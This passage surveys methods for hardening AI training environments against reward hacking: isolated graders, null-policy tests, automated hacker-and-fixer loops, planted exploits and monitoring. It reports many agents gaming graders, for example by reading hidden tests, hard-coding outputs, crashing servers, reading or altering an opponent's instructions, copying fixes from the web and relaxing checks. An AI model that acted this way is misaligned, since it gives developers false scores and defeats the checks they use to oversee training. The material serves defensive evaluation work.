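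Starting each run in a new container discards whatever the previous run changed inside its own container. To check whether anything still carries over, a designer can write a different random string to every place the agent can write, including temporary folders, databases, package caches and messages. If a string appears in a later run, the designer knows where it came from. The test should use the agent's own account, because an administrator may see different folders. It would miss some kinds of leak, such as a full disk or a shared random-number generator.

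Separate containers can also share an outside service. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during training used an internal software management system, which a new container would not have reset. Xiaomi avoids many such links by building local imitations of the software its agents use. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, these imitations keep all their data inside the run's own sandbox, which returns to a fixed starting state each time.

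### Keeping the grader out of reach

General Reasoning's agents could rewrite almost any file in their sandbox, so the company decided to trust nothing inside it. *Avalon-M1* explains that correct answers stay on a separate server and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when the agent submits. The server also lists the programming tools and graded inputs, then compares that list with one made at the start. An agent can fake the date of a file's last edit, but not the separate record of when the file's details last changed, because that would require permission to set the clock.

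The server repeats the comparison after grading and before giving credit. But the tests are in the sandbox while they run, so the program under test might read them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions did in METR's evaluation.

Moving the whole grader to a location the agent's code can't read removes this weakness. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark in which a coding agent repairs a faulty reinforcement learning agent. The coding agent works in one container, and a second container holds an unchangeable copy of the environment and computes the score. They call the scoring tamper-proof, but they have only published a design, so nobody has yet attacked it.

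The grader still needs to receive the agent's work. Zeng and colleagues run the reference solution in a throwaway sandbox, note which files it changes, and use this to decide which of the agent's files to copy. They start with a deliberately broad list and narrow it when an attack gets through.

A separate grader can still accept a result for the wrong reason. In CAISI's tests, some agents passed a security task by overloading a server until it crashed. Xiaomi's security tasks ask the agent to trigger a particular bug, and the grader accepts a crash only if both its type and its location in the code match that bug. This rewards the agent for triggering the intended bug rather than for causing any crash.

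Races need a different repair. To avoid rewarding two agents for the same task, the grader should check and record a claim to the reward in one operation that nothing can interrupt, then run the tests. The second agent then can't claim the reward, even if the tests take 30 seconds. If the grader crashes after recording a claim, it has to release the claim, or a correct solution will earn nothing. The harness should also stop every program the agent started before copying the final work, so that nothing can change during grading.

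### Environments written as pure functions

A pure function is a piece of code whose output depends only on its inputs and that changes nothing else. A designer can write an environment's step this way:

(s′, o, r) = f(s, a, k),

where s is the current state, a is the action and k is a random key. The function returns the next state s′, the observation o and the reward r. The environment keeps no memory between calls, so everything that can affect the next step is in s, a or k.

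This removes most of the problems with saved and restored state. To save an Atari game or a physics simulation, the harness stores the state s, and to replay it exactly, it also stores the random keys. A reset that takes only a random key can't carry anything over from the last run. This is also easy to test, because two calls with the same inputs should give the same outputs, whatever ran in between.

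JAX, a library for fast numerical programs, encourages this style, and Rachum and colleagues plan to write their environments in it. But JAX doesn't fully enforce the style. If a function reads a global setting, JAX may store the setting's value when it first compiles the function and keep using that value after the setting changes, which is a form of stale state.

Errors in an environment's rules remain when the rules are written as pure functions. Explicit Euler adds the same false energy each time, and a grader that misclassifies a hallucination as the Oracle does so every time. JAX can even hide an error, because by default a program that reads the eleventh item of a ten-item array gets the tenth item instead of an error.

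The method suits grid worlds and physics simulations much better than software projects. A coding agent's environment includes a file system, running programs and sometimes a network, which together are hard to write as one function. A new container for each run is the nearest practical substitute.

### Policies that should score zero

Before training, designers can test an environment by running simple agents that clearly lack the skill it is meant to reward. One does nothing, another always gives the same answer, a third answers at random, and a fourth returns its input unchanged. All of them should score about zero. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't require designers to guess how an agent might cheat.

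*Avalon-M1* describes several environments that failed. In one, agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests of one function required it to report failure. The top three runs scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and each got about 80% of its score by making that function always report failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In a chemistry task, agents had to name the ingredients of a reaction, and the grader scored their answers by similarity to the true ingredients. Naming the product as its own ingredient scored 0.67, because a product shares most of its structure with its ingredients.

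Designers can fix many of these scores by subtracting what chance would earn. Suppose a program has to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. Let p be the share of valid inputs it accepts and q the share of invalid inputs it rejects. A statistic called Youden's J is

J = p + q − 1.

J is zero both for a program that accepts everything (p = 1, q = 0) and for a coin flip (p = q = 0.5). One of General Reasoning's environments instead multiplied p by q, which gives zero for a constant answer but 0.25 for a coin flip. In a simulation, the coin flip would have scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial but real solution.

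Wafer would also have found that its softmax task allowed too large an error if it had tested a kernel that returned only zeros. But simple policies reveal only simple faults. For example, none of them would have learned to eat a yellow mold in NetHack.

### Agents that search for exploits

A more demanding test is to tell a capable agent to cheat. Xiaomi had an agent search its environments for leaks and gave it examples of known exploits. The agent also found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training.

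Zhong and colleagues also automated the repairs. One language-model agent, the hacker, tries to pass without doing the task. A fixer changes the grader to block whatever worked, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that real solutions still pass. The hacker then attacks the new grader. The hacker can read the grader's code, which is meant to make up for the hacker being weaker than future agents.

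On KernelBench, the researchers saved compute by checking each repair against the reference solution instead of using a solver. The final grader rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest kernel. The fixer had blocked the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, and the check missed this because the reference solution never used that function. After another repair, attacks still failed and 98% of honest kernels from Gemini 3.1 Pro passed.

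The perfect defence is less impressive than it sounds because Zhong and colleagues tested it on one recorded set of attacks on one task. They scored the same kernels against every version of the grader, so the attackers couldn't adapt. Their results also show why a search that finds no exploits is weak evidence of safety. When the hacker couldn't read the grader's code or share repairs between tasks, it stopped finding exploits after two rounds, yet 52% of attacks based on published exploits still worked.

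Zeng and colleagues combined this loop with a separate grader and stricter checks on each repair. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models attacked the repaired tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

| Rounds of repair | Attack with no help | Attack with published exploits | Attack with the grader's code | Honest attempt |
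|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate grader only) | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

Most of the gain came in the early rounds, and an attacker who had the grader's code still usually won, so designers have good reason to hide that code even after 15 rounds.

Alternating between attacks and repairs worked better than making one large repair. Opus 5 with the grader's code attacked successfully in 63.1% of runs after the alternating repairs, compared with 83.3% when the fixer saw up to 15 attacks at once and made a single repair under the same checks. A bug in the astronomy library Astropy, used as one of the tasks, shows why. The hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests borrowed from another library. The fixer wrote a new function, the hacker found a way to overwrite it, and the fixer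 then put the comparisons directly into the test. The single repair left the borrowed function in place because no attack had yet drawn attention to it.

Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks without help before the repairs. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. Some of those 201 may still be exploitable, since an attack that works 30% of the time fails three times in a row in about a third of cases. The experiment also left out tasks that Luna couldn't solve, and these may be harder to protect.

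Video game companies use reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts trained agents to find exploits and other common problems in shooting games and to test more of each game. Later work by the same group rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. For example, a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to a place falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent keeps looking for new places. If it reaches a room that should be sealed, the designers know there is a gap in a wall.

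An agent trained only to win may stop exploring once it has one good exploit. Rewarding novelty keeps it searching, but an agent rewarded only for novelty often won't find an exploit that takes many steps, such as the hallucination trick in NetHack.

### Planted bugs

Developers who search an environment for unknown bugs can't tell how many they missed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* presents text games with known exploits built in. A layer of software around each game gives the agent a small file system, and fixed rules record when the agent uses an exploit. This avoids the cost and errors of having people or language models judge each run.

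The 21 games contain four kinds of exploit. In 13 single-player games, the solution is in a hidden file. Five of these also have a bug in source code that the agent can read. The Wordle program, for example, fills in the missing letters of a short guess with the correct ones. The Sudoku program accepts zeros and ignores them when it checks for a win. In eight two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's private instructions, or add text to what the opponent sees.

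Each of 12 models played five series of three games in each environment. The table shows the average share of series with at least one exploit, and the models with the lowest and highest rates.

| Exploit | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Planted bug | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
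| Changing what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A model's rate for one exploit is a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the planted bugs least but interfered with its opponent far more than any other model did. However, the planted-bug rates come from only about 25 series per model, so a rate near 35% has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, and many differences between models may be due to chance.

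In smaller experiments with five models, exploits generally became more common as the games got harder. Telling models to follow the rules reduced exploits, and forbidding hacking reduced them further, but no instruction eliminated them. Threatening a model with replacement had little effect. In a series of ten Wordle games, three models often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. This is a reason to look for the first exploit in a long run.

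The rates probably include some innocent behaviour, because the rules count any reading of a hidden solution as an exploit and the standard instructions didn't specify which files agents could open. A low rate can also mean that a model didn't find the exploit, rather than that it avoided using it.

Designers could plant bugs in an environment to estimate how many real ones remain. If a testing agent finds eight of ten planted bugs and 12 real ones, its 80% success rate suggests that there were about 15 real bugs, so about three remain. This assumes that planted and real bugs are equally hard to find, but planted ones may well be easier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also warns that its method needs a clean starting environment and is poorly suited to complex environments that already have bugs.

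### Watching the training

Some exploits appear only when an agent has become skilled enough to use them, so testing has to continue during training. One easy check is to monitor for large groups of identical partial scores. Genuine attempts at a long task rarely get exactly the same partial score, so such a group suggests that the agent is giving the same answer every time.

A sudden jump in score can also reveal an exploit. On a benchmark of 700 tasks, an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a change of more than about five points from one test to the next is unlikely to be chance. Poolside's weekend jump on SWE-Bench Pro was well above this. But a check for such jumps would miss an exploit that adds half a point a day, even though the score would rise by 20 points in 40 days.

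Reconstructing the best runs can reveal defects that neither method would. In a General Reasoning environment, agents wrote compilers for the C programming language. The grader changed the names and spacing in its test programs to stop agents from storing the expected outputs. One agent's compiler ignored names and spacing, so it recognised all 518 altered programs and looked up their stored outputs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289, so anyone looking only at the score would have thought it was a very good compiler.

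Language models can read far more runs than people can, but when exploits are rare, a larger share of the runs they flag are honest. Suppose a model used as a judge catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. If 1% of 25,000 runs contain an exploit, it flags 225 runs with exploits and 495 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. If three-quarters of the runs contain exploits, as in the audit by Zhong and colleagues, more than 99% of its flags are correct. Their manual check, which found no false alarms in 49 tasks, is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would perform in ordinary training.

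The judge's instructions and evidence also matter. Jain didn't tell Cursor's auditing model whether each run had passed, so it couldn't treat success as a sign of cheating. Adams and colleagues at Poolside found that well-instructed judges were highly effective at flagging particular kinds of exploit, but didn't give error rates. They say such judges catch only the kinds of exploit people already know about, so Poolside also has people and language-model agents continuously review samples of runs. It records network requests made during the runs to make this review easier.

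### Whether hardening is enough

*Avalon-M1* advises designers to "close the property, not the symptom". The altered C programs treated a symptom, because they blocked one way of recognising the tests. Rewriting constants and adding unnecessary brackets made the stored table fail on 98.6% of programs, but a better table might still have worked. Generating new test programs for each submission directly checks the property designers want, which is that the compiler works on programs it has never seen.

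General Reasoning applied the same principle to tasks that require a program written from scratch. Agents passed some of these by starting an existing program or by copying a library under a new name. For programs in Rust, the grader now inspects the source and the build before running anything. It rejects code that bypasses the language's safety rules, functions that start other programs, and any component not on an approved list. The checks don't require guessing which existing program an agent will use.

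Adams and colleagues argue that when agents have network access, some exploits "cannot be fixed by benchmark design alone". They want clearer instructions, penalties for breaking them, and scores that account for how an agent reached its result.

The best evidence for hardening comes from comparing the same tasks before and after it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed almost the same at 83.2% and 82.8%. Stronger boundaries around the grader had the largest effect of any single measure, cutting exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. The stricter Cursor rerun also lowered scores that had depended on known fixes.

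Some of the evidence for Poolside's view comes from General Reasoning itself. After both companies cleaned the Git history, their agents searched the network for fixes. Some tasks can't work offline, such as one in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that requires a YouTube video. In that task, another company's agent searched a speedrunning website for the solution.

General Reasoning responds by controlling network access in more detail. Its rules can allow or block a particular site, page or type of request, and they become stricter after the environment has installed its software. A logging mode records what a rule would block without blocking it, so designers can see how the rule would affect honest work before they enforce it. For Go projects, the company had to write separate rules to block the project and every copy under another owner's name. This works for copies that someone has identified, but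 another website may still have the answer.

Warning agents against unintended behaviour can reduce it without ending it. Poolside's warning against copying had this effect, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports similar results. Adams and colleagues report that the team behind Harbor, a testing framework, saw drastic drops in such behaviour on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after adding similar warnings, but they give no figures. They argue that an explicit rule is useful even when agents break it, because it makes penalising them fair.

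Some evidence suggests that judging the process improves training. Xiaomi compared two versions of a smaller model, one trained on test results alone and one whose grader also compared how well successful attempts had solved the task. The version trained on test results alone increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and changed settings just for the tests, while the other tended to make smaller, more precise changes. Xiaomi was reporting on its own method, and the result concerns poor workarounds more than environment defects, but it supports Poolside's claim that a passing test does not provide enough information.

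The two positions overlap, since Poolside also cleans its repositories and General Reasoning also audits its agents' behaviour. Hardening should be enough when a task is new or private and the agent can't get the answer. When the answer is public and the agent needs the open web, no list of blocked sites can be complete, so designers have to judge what the agent did or choose another task.

Both approaches can block honest work. General Reasoning had to fix hidden results or false alarms in 23 environments, and now prefers warnings that a person can review over permanent blocks. On Terminal Bench, the loop built by Zhong and colleagues lowered the success rate of blind attacks from 39% to 17%, but also lowered the pass rate of honest attempts from 76% to 65%. One repaired grader rejected a sound statistical method because it differed from the reference. After each repair, Zeng and colleagues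 replayed known solutions and had an agent solve the task afresh, which mostly avoided this problem. Without these checks and a review of each repair, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

Restrictions can also remove the skill that a task should measure. Poolside considers web search an essential ability for an agent, so a score from an environment without web access may be a poor predictor of how well the agent will work for a customer. Judging the agent's process, rather than restricting it, costs money. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and 12.7% of that (about $330,000) went to grading, which included ranking good solutions as well as catching exploits.

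Neither kind of repair works for a few tasks. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to erase a file by overwriting it several times. Inside a container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the grader can't use what remains to check whether the agent overwrote the file. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need different infrastructure. A judge could read the agent's commands, but the agent may have replaced the program those commands run.
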